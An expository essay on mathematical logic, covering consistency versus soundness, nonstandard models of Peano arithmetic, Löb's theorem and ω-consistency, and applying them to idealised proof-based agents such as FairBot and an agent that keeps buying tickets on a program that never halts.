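# Consistent but unsound reasoning: why an agent's internal checks cannot detect it

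## Consistency, truth and what a theory can say about itself

A set of beliefs is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and sound if everything that follows from it is true. A sound set must be consistent, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent set can still contain false beliefs. Mathematical logic defines both properties exactly, and its theorems settle much about which of them a reasoner can establish that it has.

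Two reasoners, Anna and Bruno, accept the same axioms about the whole numbers and follow the same rules of inference. Both are watching a computer program that will run forever, although their axioms prove neither that it will halt nor that it won't. Anna also assumes that the program never halts, while Bruno assumes that it eventually does. Bruno's assumption is false, but neither reasoner will ever derive a contradiction. Bruno can watch the program for a million steps, accept at each step that it is still running, and keep his assumption, because he hasn't assumed that it halts by any particular step. Such programs exist by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

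### Theories and models

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck, 2022) instead applies the word to the axioms alone. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference. So a machine can check a proof line by line without interpreting the formulas.

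The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor ("plus one", written S), addition, multiplication and less-than, so SS0 names 2. Some of its axioms are basic: zero is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), and a similar pair for multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula A(x) of the language: if 0 satisfies A, and Sx satisfies A whenever x does, then every number satisfies A.

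Formulas are only strings of symbols until someone interprets them. An interpretation fixes a domain of objects and a meaning for each symbol, and a model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true. The standard, or intended, model of PA has the natural numbers as its domain and gives the symbols their usual meanings. A theory may have other models too. Heck's example concerns Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a weak theory with much the same basic axioms as PA but no induction. The example adds Augustus Caesar to the natural numbers, makes him his own successor, and lets any sum that involves him equal him. With a similar stipulation for products, every axiom of Q is true in this model, but "no number is its own successor" is false. So Q cannot prove that sentence, even though it proves, for each particular natural number, that this number is not its own successor. PA proves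 the general sentence by a short induction, so no model of PA can contain an object that is its own successor, but some models of PA do contain other objects in addition to the natural numbers.

A theory T is consistent if there is no formula A such that T proves both A and not-A. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language, including 0 = 1. T is sound if every theorem of T is true in the standard model. Consistency depends only on which strings can be derived from which others, so one can define it without mentioning numbers, but the definition of soundness refers to the numbers themselves.

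The word "sound" has two other uses that are easily confused with this one. A single argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. "All metals are solid at room temperature; mercury is a metal; so mercury is solid at room temperature" is valid but not sound, because the first premise is false. A system of inference rules is sound if everything derived by the rules is true in every model of the premises. Bruno uses the same rules as Anna, which are sound in that sense, and an inspector who checked each of his inferences would find no fault. His theory is still unsound because one of its axioms is false.

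### Four kinds of claim about a program

Whether a consistent theory can prove a false statement of arithmetic depends on the statement's logical form. Logicians classify these statements by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every number" and "for some number". A quantifier is bounded if it has an upper limit, as in "for some number below 100".

| Class | Form | Example | What running the program can establish |
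|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | bounded quantifiers only | "p halts within 100 steps" | the truth or falsity of the claim |
| Σ1 | for some t, a bounded condition holds | "p halts" | its truth, if it is true |
| Π1 | for every t, a bounded condition holds | "p never halts" | its falsity, if it is false |
| Π2 | for every x there is some t such that a bounded condition holds | "p halts on every input" | neither |

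A finite computation settles a bounded claim, and PA keeps pace with it: PA proves every true bounded sentence and refutes every false one. PA also proves every true Σ1 sentence, a fact that logicians call Σ1-completeness. The reason is that one can copy a finite run out as a proof. Suppose p halts at step 5,000. Code each state of the machine as a number, and the run becomes a list of arithmetical facts, each to the effect that one number results from another by a simple calculation. PA proves all true facts of this sort from its basic axioms. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, it is enough to use x + Sy = S(x + y) twice and x + 0 = x once:

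SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0

Together, the derivations for all 5,000 steps form a proof that p has halted at step 5,000, from which "there is a step at which p has halted" follows by logic. The argument doesn't need induction, and as Heck shows, even Q is Σ1-complete.

No consistent theory containing Q refutes every false Σ1 sentence. If p runs forever, no finite part of its run proves that it does. Π2 claims are harder still, because a theory can prove every case without proving the generalisation. Goodstein's theorem is a well-known example. A certain rule generates a sequence of numbers from any starting number, and Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For each starting number, "this sequence reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the statement about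 all starting numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts.

### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

PA is a theory in first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over the objects in the domain and not over sets of them. The main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, was the completeness theorem for this logic. In the form that matters here, it states that every consistent theory is true in some model. (The word "complete" is awkward in this field. A logic is complete if its rules suffice to derive whatever the premises imply; a theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Gödel proved that first-order logic is complete and, soon afterwards, that theories such as PA are not.)

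So any consistent theory, however mistaken about the natural numbers, is a correct description of something. What that something may look like is clear from a short construction. Add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction from these axioms would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new ones, and those are true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough number. Hence there is no such proof. The enlarged theory is consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. All the axioms of PA are true in that model, which nevertheless contains an object larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Logicians call such objects nonstandard numbers. The number line of the model looks like this:

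```
0  1  2  3 ...      ... c-1  c  c+1 ...      ... 2c-1  2c  2c+1 ...
ordinary numbers    nonstandard numbers, in blocks
```

There is no first nonstandard number, because every number except 0 has a predecessor, and the predecessor of a nonstandard number is also nonstandard. Each nonstandard number therefore belongs to a block that extends endlessly in both directions, like the integers. Another block lies halfway between the block around c and the block around 2c, and the same holds for any two blocks.

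Induction cannot rule these objects out as it ruled out Caesar. That would require a formula true of the ordinary numbers and of nothing else, and PA's language has none in a model that contains other objects. Any such formula would be true of 0 and of the successor of anything it was true of, so by induction it would be true of everything in the model, including c.

Bruno's theory is consistent, so it has a model, and in that model the program he is watching halts. It halts at a nonstandard step, because for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on, his theory proves that the program is still running at that step. "The program halts eventually" is therefore true in the model, even though the actual program never halts.

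### Consistency as a sentence of arithmetic

To ask what a theory proves about itself, we first have to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel did this by assigning a number to every symbol, every sequence of symbols and every sequence of formulas, so that a mechanical procedure can convert any expression to its number and back. For example, products of prime powers can encode the sequence 3, 1, 2 as 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the sequence.

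Since a machine can check proofs, the relation "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" is computable, and the language of arithmetic can express it. We write □A for the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T". The consistency statement Con(T) is the Π1 sentence not-□(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. It is true exactly if a program that searches through all the numbers for such a proof never halts.

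For any consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic (Q is enough), some sentence in the language of T is neither provable nor refutable in T. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in the version J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936. Gödel's argument uses the diagonal lemma, a general method for constructing, from any formula F(x), a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if F holds of the code of D". Taking F(x) to be "x is not provable in T" gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to not-□G. If T proved G, some number would code the proof, so □G would be a true Σ1 sentence and T would prove it. By the equivalence, T would also prove not-G and so be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of G.

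T doesn't prove not-G either, if its Σ1 theorems are true. Rosser constructed a different sentence that T can neither prove nor refute as long as T is consistent. PA's theorems are all true, so PA can neither prove nor refute Gödel's original sentence G. A program that searches for a proof of G in PA is therefore of the kind that Anna and Bruno were watching. It never halts, and PA proves neither that it halts nor that it doesn't.

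Unprovability is always relative to a theory, so this does not prove that some truths are beyond all proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the theorems points out. One can add G to T as an axiom, and the larger theory then proves G in one line, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, sound and complete, but no program can list it, so a reasoner who has to start from axioms cannot use it.

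By the second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent and contains PA, then T does not prove Con(T). It follows that PA plus the denial of Con(PA) is consistent. The limit is again on what T proves, not on what anyone can find out about T. In 1936, for example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using a principle that PA does not prove, induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers.

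### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, rather than to its own unprovability as Gödel's sentence is. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, led to a more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an anonymous referee who turned out to be Henkin. This result, Löb's theorem, is that if T proves "□A implies A", then T proves A. PA therefore proves "if A is provable, then A" only where it proves A, even though the implication is true for every A because everything PA proves is true.

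The proof needs three facts about □, the derivability conditions, which hold for PA and for the theories that extend it:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves that □(A implies B) and □A together imply □B.
3. T proves that □A implies □□A.

Condition 1 is a case of Σ1-completeness, condition 2 holds because two proofs can be joined end to end, and condition 3 is condition 1 carried out inside T. Suppose that T proves "□A implies A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows that T then proves A, roughly as follows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C such that T proves "C if and only if (□C implies A)". By conditions 1 and 2, T proves that □C implies □(□C implies A), and hence that □C and □□C together imply □A. By condition 3, T proves that □C implies □□C, so T proves that □C implies □A. Since T proves that □A implies A, it also proves that □C implies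 A. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence for C, so T proves C. By condition 1, T then proves □C, and since T proves that □C implies A, it proves A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows quickly from Löb's theorem. Suppose that T proves Con(T), that is, not-□(0 = 1). A false antecedent implies anything, so T also proves "□(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1. So if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent.

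The theorem depends on the derivability conditions. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, describes theories that get around it by having consistency "built-in". In such a theory, a proof of A counts as a proof only if no proof of A's negation is equally short or shorter. If PA is consistent, the version modified in this way has exactly the same theorems, and it proves its own consistency. Whittle objects that Frege's system of 1893, which is inconsistent, would also become consistent if modified in this way. Passing a test that Frege's system can pass after such a change is no evidence in favour of PA. Whittle then looks for better theories that prove their own consistency, using a new provability predicate that need not satisfy all the usual conditions, and argues that these conditions are negotiable. That seems right as a reading of what Gödel proved, because the theorem is about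 the sentence Con(T) and predicates that behave as □ does. It holds without exception for a reasoner who uses the ordinary notion of proof.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Researchers in decision theory and AI safety have applied these theorems to an idealised agent. The agent has a theory T, which contains PA and perhaps some axioms about its surroundings. It searches through the proofs of T, and when it finds a proof that an action is good, it takes that action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a version in which the agent's goal is a logical statement g, and the agent acts only if it can prove that the action implies g. Such an agent needs a consistent theory, because from an inconsistent one it could prove that any action implies g, even one that does not.

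*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a simple agent called FairBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. To see why, let A be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If A is provable, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so "□A implies A" is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem so is A.

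In other cases, the same theorem hinders the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that may act only after it has proved a certain statement. The machine might have a short proof that the statement is provable, even though the proof of the statement itself is astronomically long. Because the machine cannot in general infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, it must write out the long proof or do nothing.

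An agent that acts on proofs can choose badly even when its theory is sound. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent can take $5 or $10, and it takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". Suppose this sentence is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because a conditional with a false antecedent always is. So the provability of the sentence implies the sentence, and by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. Everything the agent proved was true, but it chose badly because it treated a vacuously true conditional as information about the $10. This fault is in how the agent uses its theorems, and is separate from the problems a false theorem would cause.

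The idealisation leaves out most of what real agents do, since it allows unlimited time for the search and has no degrees of belief. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but to act in the world it must assume a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to the environments it might be in. It also notes that AI advanced recently by moving from logic to statistical learning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers a different model, in which agents have strong evidence rather than proofs for their beliefs and do not always know whether they know something. The paper presents its logic, in which Löb's theorem is not derivable, as better suited to human-like agents with imperfect information. Such agents can be misled by weak evidence or bad luck as well as by bad assumptions. The proof-based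 agent makes no errors of inference, so if it proves something false, at least one of its axioms is false.

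## A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

The usual example of a false axiom that leads to no contradiction is ¬Con(PA), the denial of PA's consistency statement. Let U be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then so is U, but U proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will find one and halt, when in fact the program runs forever.

### Consistent, but wrong about one program

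Suppose that U proved 0 = 1. Then PA would be inconsistent, for the following reasons:

1. PA alone would prove "if ¬Con(PA), then 0 = 1", because one can always turn an extra axiom into the antecedent of a conditional.
2. PA proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it would also prove Con(PA).
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA proves Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, U is consistent. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gave U as an example of a consistent theory that proves a false sentence. This argument may not persuade a sceptic about PA, so Solovay added a version that replaces PA with Robinson arithmetic. The argument can then be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, which logicians generally treat as the standard for reasoning about finite objects alone.

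The false theorem is the new axiom itself, the Σ1 sentence that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. U therefore proves that a program searching all the numbers for such a proof will halt, but since PA is consistent, the program runs forever.

For each particular number n, however, U gets the matter right. "n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" is a false bounded claim, which PA refutes. The theorems of U therefore include all of these:

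```
0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA
1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA
2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA
...
some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA
```

Logicians call a theory with this pattern of theorems ω-inconsistent. The pattern doesn't produce a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many lines of the list, and those lines allow the number in the last line to be larger than any they rule out. To contradict the last line, U would have to prove that no number codes such a proof, and it cannot derive this from the separate cases.

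U proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that PA proves every sentence, but this does not make U itself inconsistent. Deriving A from "PA proves A" would require the further assumption that whatever PA proves is true. U's axioms include every axiom of PA, but not this assumption.

U also proves its own inconsistency, because it can prove that any proof in PA is also a proof in U. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) describes an odd consequence of theories of this kind. Adding the true sentence that U is consistent makes the theory inconsistent, while adding the false sentence that U is inconsistent leaves it consistent, because U already proves that sentence. So a reasoner who started from U and accepted only additions that caused no contradiction would reject the true sentence and accept the false one.

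### Where the supposed proof is

In any model of U, some object satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". This object is a nonstandard number, like the step at which Bruno's program halts, because U proves for each ordinary number that it does not code such a proof. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls the object a "monster" proof, which corresponds to no derivation anyone could write down.

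Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, examines which axioms the monster proof uses. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. These consistency statements are true in every model of PA, so no ordinary finite list of PA's axioms can yield the contradiction. The list that the monster proof uses must therefore be nonstandard, which means that some of its entries are nonstandard numbers. These entries satisfy the formula "x codes an axiom of PA", but they don't code axioms, or even formulas, because the formulas would have to be infinitely long. So the model differs from the ordinary numbers even in what counts as an axiom of PA.

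Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2016), in *Illusory Models of Peano Arithmetic*, call such models "insane". Every sentence counts as a theorem of PA in them, since everything follows from a contradiction. Such a model can still look normal up to a nonstandard number. Solovay, in *Injecting inconsistencies into models of PA*, showed that under certain conditions, given a model of PA and a nonstandard number n in it, there is a second model that agrees with the first below n but has a proof of 0 = 1 whose code is less than 2^(2^n).

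PA has as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers, according to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013), and Con(PA) is true in some of them and false in others. The models of U are not especially remote from ordinary mathematics. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) discusses a theorem, going back to Paul Bernays, that every consistent theory has a model whose objects are natural numbers and whose relations are definable in arithmetic. One can therefore build a model of U from the natural numbers by giving "plus", "times" and "less than" new meanings. U is true in this model, although it is false under the usual meanings. David Hilbert made a similar point in 1925 when he remarked that the consistency of Euclidean geometry does not imply that it applies to reality.

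Artemov draws a more radical conclusion from the monster proofs. In a nonstandard model, "for every number" in Con(PA) also ranges over nonstandard numbers, whereas Hilbert's original notion of consistency concerned only finite derivations. Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a series of sentences, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", one for each n. PA can prove that a certain computable function produces a proof of each sentence in the series, and Artemov takes this to be a proof of PA's consistency within PA. Logicians may disagree about whether this rescues Hilbert's programme. It doesn't help detect what is wrong with U, because U contains PA and therefore has the same proof, even though it also proves ¬Con(PA).

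### What consistency guarantees

U proves a false statement about a program that never halts, but there are many false statements it cannot prove. Let T be any consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic.

Every bounded claim that T proves is true. Suppose T proved a false one, B, such as "this program halts within 100 steps". Then not-B would be a true bounded claim, so Robinson arithmetic would prove it, and T would too. T would then be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

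Suppose next that T proves a false Π1 claim, "every number passes the test". Then some number, say 4,096, fails. "4,096 fails the test" is a true bounded claim, so T proves it. But T also proves "4,096 passes the test", as an instance of the general claim, so T would again be inconsistent. So every Π1 claim that T proves is also true.

This argument does not extend to Σ1 claims. If a Π1 claim is false, a single number refutes it, and T can check that number. A false Σ1 claim has no example, and T can verify for any given number that it isn't one, but these checks never produce a contradiction. A consistent theory can therefore prove a false Σ1 claim, and U does. Since U is also Σ1-complete, for every program that halts, U proves that it halts, but U also proves this of some programs that never halt.

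Peter Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* calls the result about Π1 claims "really rather remarkable", because it means we can use a theory without believing it. Fermat's Last Theorem is a Π1 claim, so a derivation of it in U would establish it, provided U is consistent, even though U has a false axiom.

U's false axiom adds no Π1 theorems to those of PA. Suppose that U proves a Π1 sentence A. Then PA + ¬A proves Con(PA). Since ¬A is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, PA + ¬A also proves that PA proves ¬A. A consistent theory that proves ¬A remains consistent when we add ¬A as an axiom, so PA + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + ¬A is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA already proves A. An agent that reasons with U can thus prove that a program runs forever exactly when an agent that reasons with PA can.

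All this depends on knowing that the theory is consistent, which may be hard to establish. Smith considers Robinson arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. The conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 claim, so the enlarged theory is consistent only if the conjecture is true. Proving the theory consistent would therefore also prove the conjecture. A false Π1 axiom, unlike a false Σ1 axiom, always produces a contradiction, which a long enough search will find.

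### "Never" and "eventually"

For computer systems, these results mean that if a consistent theory proves that a system never does X, and a machine can recognise X when it happens, then the system never does X. But if the theory proves that the system eventually does Y, the system may never do Y. Both conclusions are about the system as the axioms describe it, so the real machine may still do X if the axioms describe the wrong code or a memory chip fails.

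Computer scientists make a similar distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions of both. It treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. If an execution violates a safety property, some finite initial part of it already rules out every continuation that would satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite initial part has some continuation that satisfies it. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, is a safety property. Termination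 is a liveness property, because a program that hasn't stopped yet might still stop.

For a program without input, "it never enters a forbidden state" is a Π1 claim if a machine can recognise the forbidden states, and "it terminates" is a Σ1 claim. In these simple cases, the distinction between safety and liveness matches the one between Π1 and Σ1. Alpern and Schneider also note that programmers prove the two kinds of property differently. For safety, they look for an invariant, something that remains true at every step. For liveness, they typically look for a quantity that goes down and cannot go down forever. This liveness argument can fail in the models of U. A countdown from a nonstandard number c goes through c−1, c−2, c−3 and so on without reaching 0 in any ordinary number of steps, although "every countdown reaches 0" is true in the model.

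The match doesn't hold in other cases. Starvation freedom, a liveness property, requires that for every step there is a later step at which a process makes progress. This is a Π2 claim, so it is harder to settle by a finite check than termination is, and consistency doesn't guarantee its truth either. Nor does consistency guarantee the truth of some safety claims, because the definition of a safety property doesn't require that a machine could recognise the bad event. Suppose that a supervisor program must never admit a job that would run forever. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, when the supervisor admits the job. But a supervisor that relied on U would admit the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, and U would prove that admitting it was not a violation.

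Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "the server eventually replies" into a safety property, "the server replies within 1,000 steps", because a failure is evident at step 1,000. For a given request and starting state, the new claim is also bounded, so a consistent theory cannot be wrong about it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for example, combines a safety property, partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right), with a liveness property, termination. If a consistent theory proves that a sorting program is totally correct on a given list, we can conclude that the program will never output the list in the wrong order, but not that it will output anything.

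### A ticket that never pays

An agent that reasons with U can buy a ticket for 10. The issuer runs the program that searches PA for a contradiction, checking a million numbers a day, and will pay the ticket holder 100 on the day the program halts. The agent takes an action if it can prove that the action leaves it with more money in the end, and it doesn't mind waiting. U proves that the program halts. From this and the terms of the ticket, the agent proves that it will eventually receive 100, for a gain of 90, so it buys the ticket.

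By the end of the first day, the program has checked the numbers from 0 to 999,999 and is still running. The agent could have predicted this, because it can prove in advance that none of these numbers codes a contradiction. The same is true on day 2 and on day 1,000. An observation could refute the agent's theory, U, only if U ruled it out. U never proves that the program halts by any particular day, because that would be a false bounded claim, and a consistent theory cannot prove one.

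If the issuer offers another ticket on the second day, the agent can use the same proof again, and it buys again. Suppose that it buys one every day:

| Day | Total paid | Total received | Final gain that the agent proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 0 | 32,850 |

The agent agrees with every figure in the second and third columns. "I have received nothing in 365 days" does not contradict "I will receive 36,500 on some later day". Both are true in any model of U, where the day of payment is a nonstandard number. The agent loses money because its belief about the program is false, even though its beliefs are consistent with one another. Anyone who knows that PA is consistent can sell the agent tickets at a sure profit of 10 each until it has no money left.

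The example depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent values money 1% less for each day it has to wait. A payment of 100 after 230 days is then worth about 9.90 today, and later payments are worth less. U proves, correctly, that the program will still be running on day 230, so the agent can prove that the ticket is worth less than its price and declines to buy it. It still believes that the program halts, but its decision now depends on bounded claims, about which U is right. A false belief about what eventually happens is most harmful to an agent that sets no limit on how long it will wait.

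### False axioms that look harmless

Hardly anyone would build an agent with U's axiom that PA is inconsistent, but the same sentence can take a form that nobody would recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that every Σ1 claim is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Since ¬Con(PA) is a Σ1 claim, it is equivalent to the claim that some particular equation has a solution. Someone who found "this equation has a solution" in a list of working assumptions would see a long polynomial, with no mention of proofs or contradictions.

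More ordinary assumptions can have the same form. Suppose an agent plans its work by searching for a timetable that meets certain conditions, with no limit on how long the search can run. All earlier searches have succeeded, so the designers add an axiom saying that this one will too. The axiom is a Σ1 claim. Suppose it is false. If PA cannot prove that no such timetable exists, the agent's theory remains consistent, and the agent will postpone other work for as long as it expects to find the timetable. It won't change its mind however long the search takes, because no delay contradicts the axiom, just as no day contradicted the ticket buyer's belief.

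The objection has some force. When an everyday search runs forever, PA can often prove that it does, since few practical programs involve a problem as hard as the consistency of PA. A false axiom that such a search will end contradicts the rest of the theory, and the agent could in principle discover this. But the shortest proof of the contradiction may be far too long for the agent to find, and until it finds one, it will wait just as it would if its theory were consistent. A false claim about the outside world can be consistent with the agent's theory even when no hard problem is involved. "The supplier will eventually deliver" is compatible with any number of days without a delivery, and unless the agent has other beliefs about the supplier, its arithmetic cannot contradict the claim.

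## Grades of error between consistency and soundness

PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a certain program halts when it actually runs forever. Some other unsound theories prove that a program halts only when it does, and their false theorems all have more quantifiers. Logicians have defined several properties between consistency and soundness, which differ in the kinds of false theorem they rule out.

### Soundness up to a level

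The classes Σ1 and Π1 begin a longer series. A Σn statement has n alternating groups of quantifiers, starting with "for some", followed by a bounded condition. A Πn statement has the same form but starts with "for every". "This program changes its answer only finitely often" is Σ2, because it means that for some step, the answer stays the same at every later step. "Some program in this infinite list halts on every input" is Σ3.

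A theory is Σn-sound if every Σn statement it proves is true. It is arithmetically sound if all its theorems in the language of PA are true. (The qualification matters only for theories with extra vocabulary.)

A Σn-sound theory also proves only true Πn+1 statements. Suppose a Σ1-sound theory proves "p halts on every input", a Π2 statement. Then it proves that p halts on input 0, on input 1 and so on. The theory is Σ1-sound, so these Σ1 statements are all true, and p halts on every input. Likewise, if a Σ1-sound theory proves that a system is free of starvation, then the system is free of starvation. Consistency alone could not guarantee this.

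For every n, a theory can be Σn-sound without being Σ(n+1)-sound. For each fixed n, the language of arithmetic can define truth for Πn statements, although it cannot define arithmetical truth in general. Let Bn be the sentence "PA refutes some true Πn statement". B0 amounts to ¬Con(PA), and every Bn is false, because PA proves only truths. Yet PA + Bn is Σn-sound, although Bn is a false Σ(n+1) statement. This follows from a stronger form of the second incompleteness theorem. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, notes that provability from a theory together with all true Πn statements obeys the same derivability conditions as ordinary provability. So PA cannot refute Bn even with all true Πn statements as extra axioms. If PA + Bn proved a false Σn statement, its negation would be a true Πn statement, and adding that negation to PA would be enough to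 refute Bn.

### ω-consistency

A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property P for which it proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on while also proving that some number lacks P. PA + ¬Con(PA) is not ω-consistent. Gödel introduced ω-consistency in 1931 to replace the assumption of soundness with what he called a "purely formal and much weaker one". Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, points out that Gödel showed in detail why ω-consistency is stronger than consistency, but never showed why it is weaker than soundness. Craig Smoryński, who found one of the main theorems about ω-consistency, called the notion "pointless".

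A theory can be Σ1-sound and still be ω-inconsistent. Let IΣn, for n of at least 1, be PA with induction only for Σn formulas. A single axiom A can replace all the axioms of IΣ(n+1), and over IΣn we can choose A to be one instance of induction, for some formula B. A is then the claim that P(k) holds for every k, where P(k) is the claim "if B holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then B holds of k".

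The theory IΣn + ¬A is ω-inconsistent. It proves P(3) by logic alone, going from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and it proves P for every other specific number in the same way. But it also proves, from ¬A, that P fails for some number.

To see that it is Σ1-sound, suppose that it proved a false Σ1 sentence S:

1. IΣn + ¬S would then prove A, and with it everything that IΣ(n+1) proves.
2. One theorem of IΣ(n+1) is that every Σ1 theorem of IΣn is true. From this and ¬S, it follows that IΣn does not prove S, or in other words that IΣn + ¬S is consistent.
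3. So IΣn + ¬S would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, which also holds for theories as weak as IΣ1, it would be inconsistent.
4. But the axioms of IΣn and ¬S are all true, so they cannot be inconsistent.

A similar argument shows that every Π(n+3) theorem of IΣn + ¬A is true. Choosing a larger n therefore places the first false theorem as high in the arithmetical hierarchy as one likes, though the theory remains ω-inconsistent. These theories must lack some of PA's induction axioms, since PA proves A. PA + Bn includes all of them and is also ω-inconsistent. For any particular Πn statement and any particular proof, PA proves that the statement is not both true and refuted by that proof, but Bn asserts that some true Πn statement is refuted by some proof.

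### The rule that no finite reasoner can apply

An ω-inconsistent theory would contradict itself if it could use one more rule of inference, the ω-rule:

```
P(0), P(1), P(2), ...
therefore, for every x, P(x)
```

The rule never leads from truths about the natural numbers to a falsehood. But it has infinitely many premises, so a reasoner who works through them one at a time never reaches the conclusion.

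No program can replace the ω-rule in general. With the rule, even Robinson arithmetic proves every true sentence of arithmetic, and no program can list exactly those sentences. Without the rule, Robinson arithmetic already proves the true sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded. A true "for every" sentence then follows by the rule from its instances, which have one fewer quantifier, and a true "for some" sentence follows from a single true instance.

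Three of the grades differ in how many rounds of the ω-rule they consider. A theory is consistent if it yields no contradiction before the first round. It is ω-consistent if it yields none after one round, in which the rule applies only to what the theory itself proves. It is consistent in ω-logic if it yields none after any number of rounds, where each round can use the results of earlier ones.

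Every Π3 theorem of an ω-consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic is true, so the theory is also Σ2-sound. Such a theory proves every true Σ1 statement, so one round of the ω-rule adds every true Π2 statement. Every true Σ3 statement then follows by ordinary logic, because it asserts that some number satisfies a Π2 condition. If the theory proved a false Π3 statement, the denial of that statement would be among these, and the extended theory would be inconsistent, which ω-consistency rules out.

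### An ω-consistent theory with a false axiom

Salehi shows that the guarantee stops there. Let ω-Con(PA) be the arithmetical sentence stating that PA is ω-consistent. It is a Π3 sentence, and it is true because PA is sound. The theory PA + ¬ω-Con(PA), which we can call W, therefore has a false Σ3 axiom. W is nevertheless ω-consistent. The argument goes back to Georg Kreisel, who in 1955 gave what Salehi believes was the first printed proof that ω-consistency is weaker than soundness:

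1. If T is ω-consistent, then for any sentence S, either T + S or T + ¬S is ω-consistent. Suppose instead that a formula P showed T + S to be ω-inconsistent and a formula R did the same for T + ¬S. Then the formula "P(x) if S, and R(x) if not S" would show that T is ω-inconsistent.
2. Adding a true Σ3 sentence S to an ω-consistent theory T leaves it ω-consistent. One round of the ω-rule yields S, so T + ¬S is ω-inconsistent, and by step 1 T + S is not.
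3. The diagonal lemma gives a Σ3 sentence K that PA proves equivalent to "PA + K is ω-inconsistent". If K were true, PA + K would be ω-inconsistent, contrary to step 2. So K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent.
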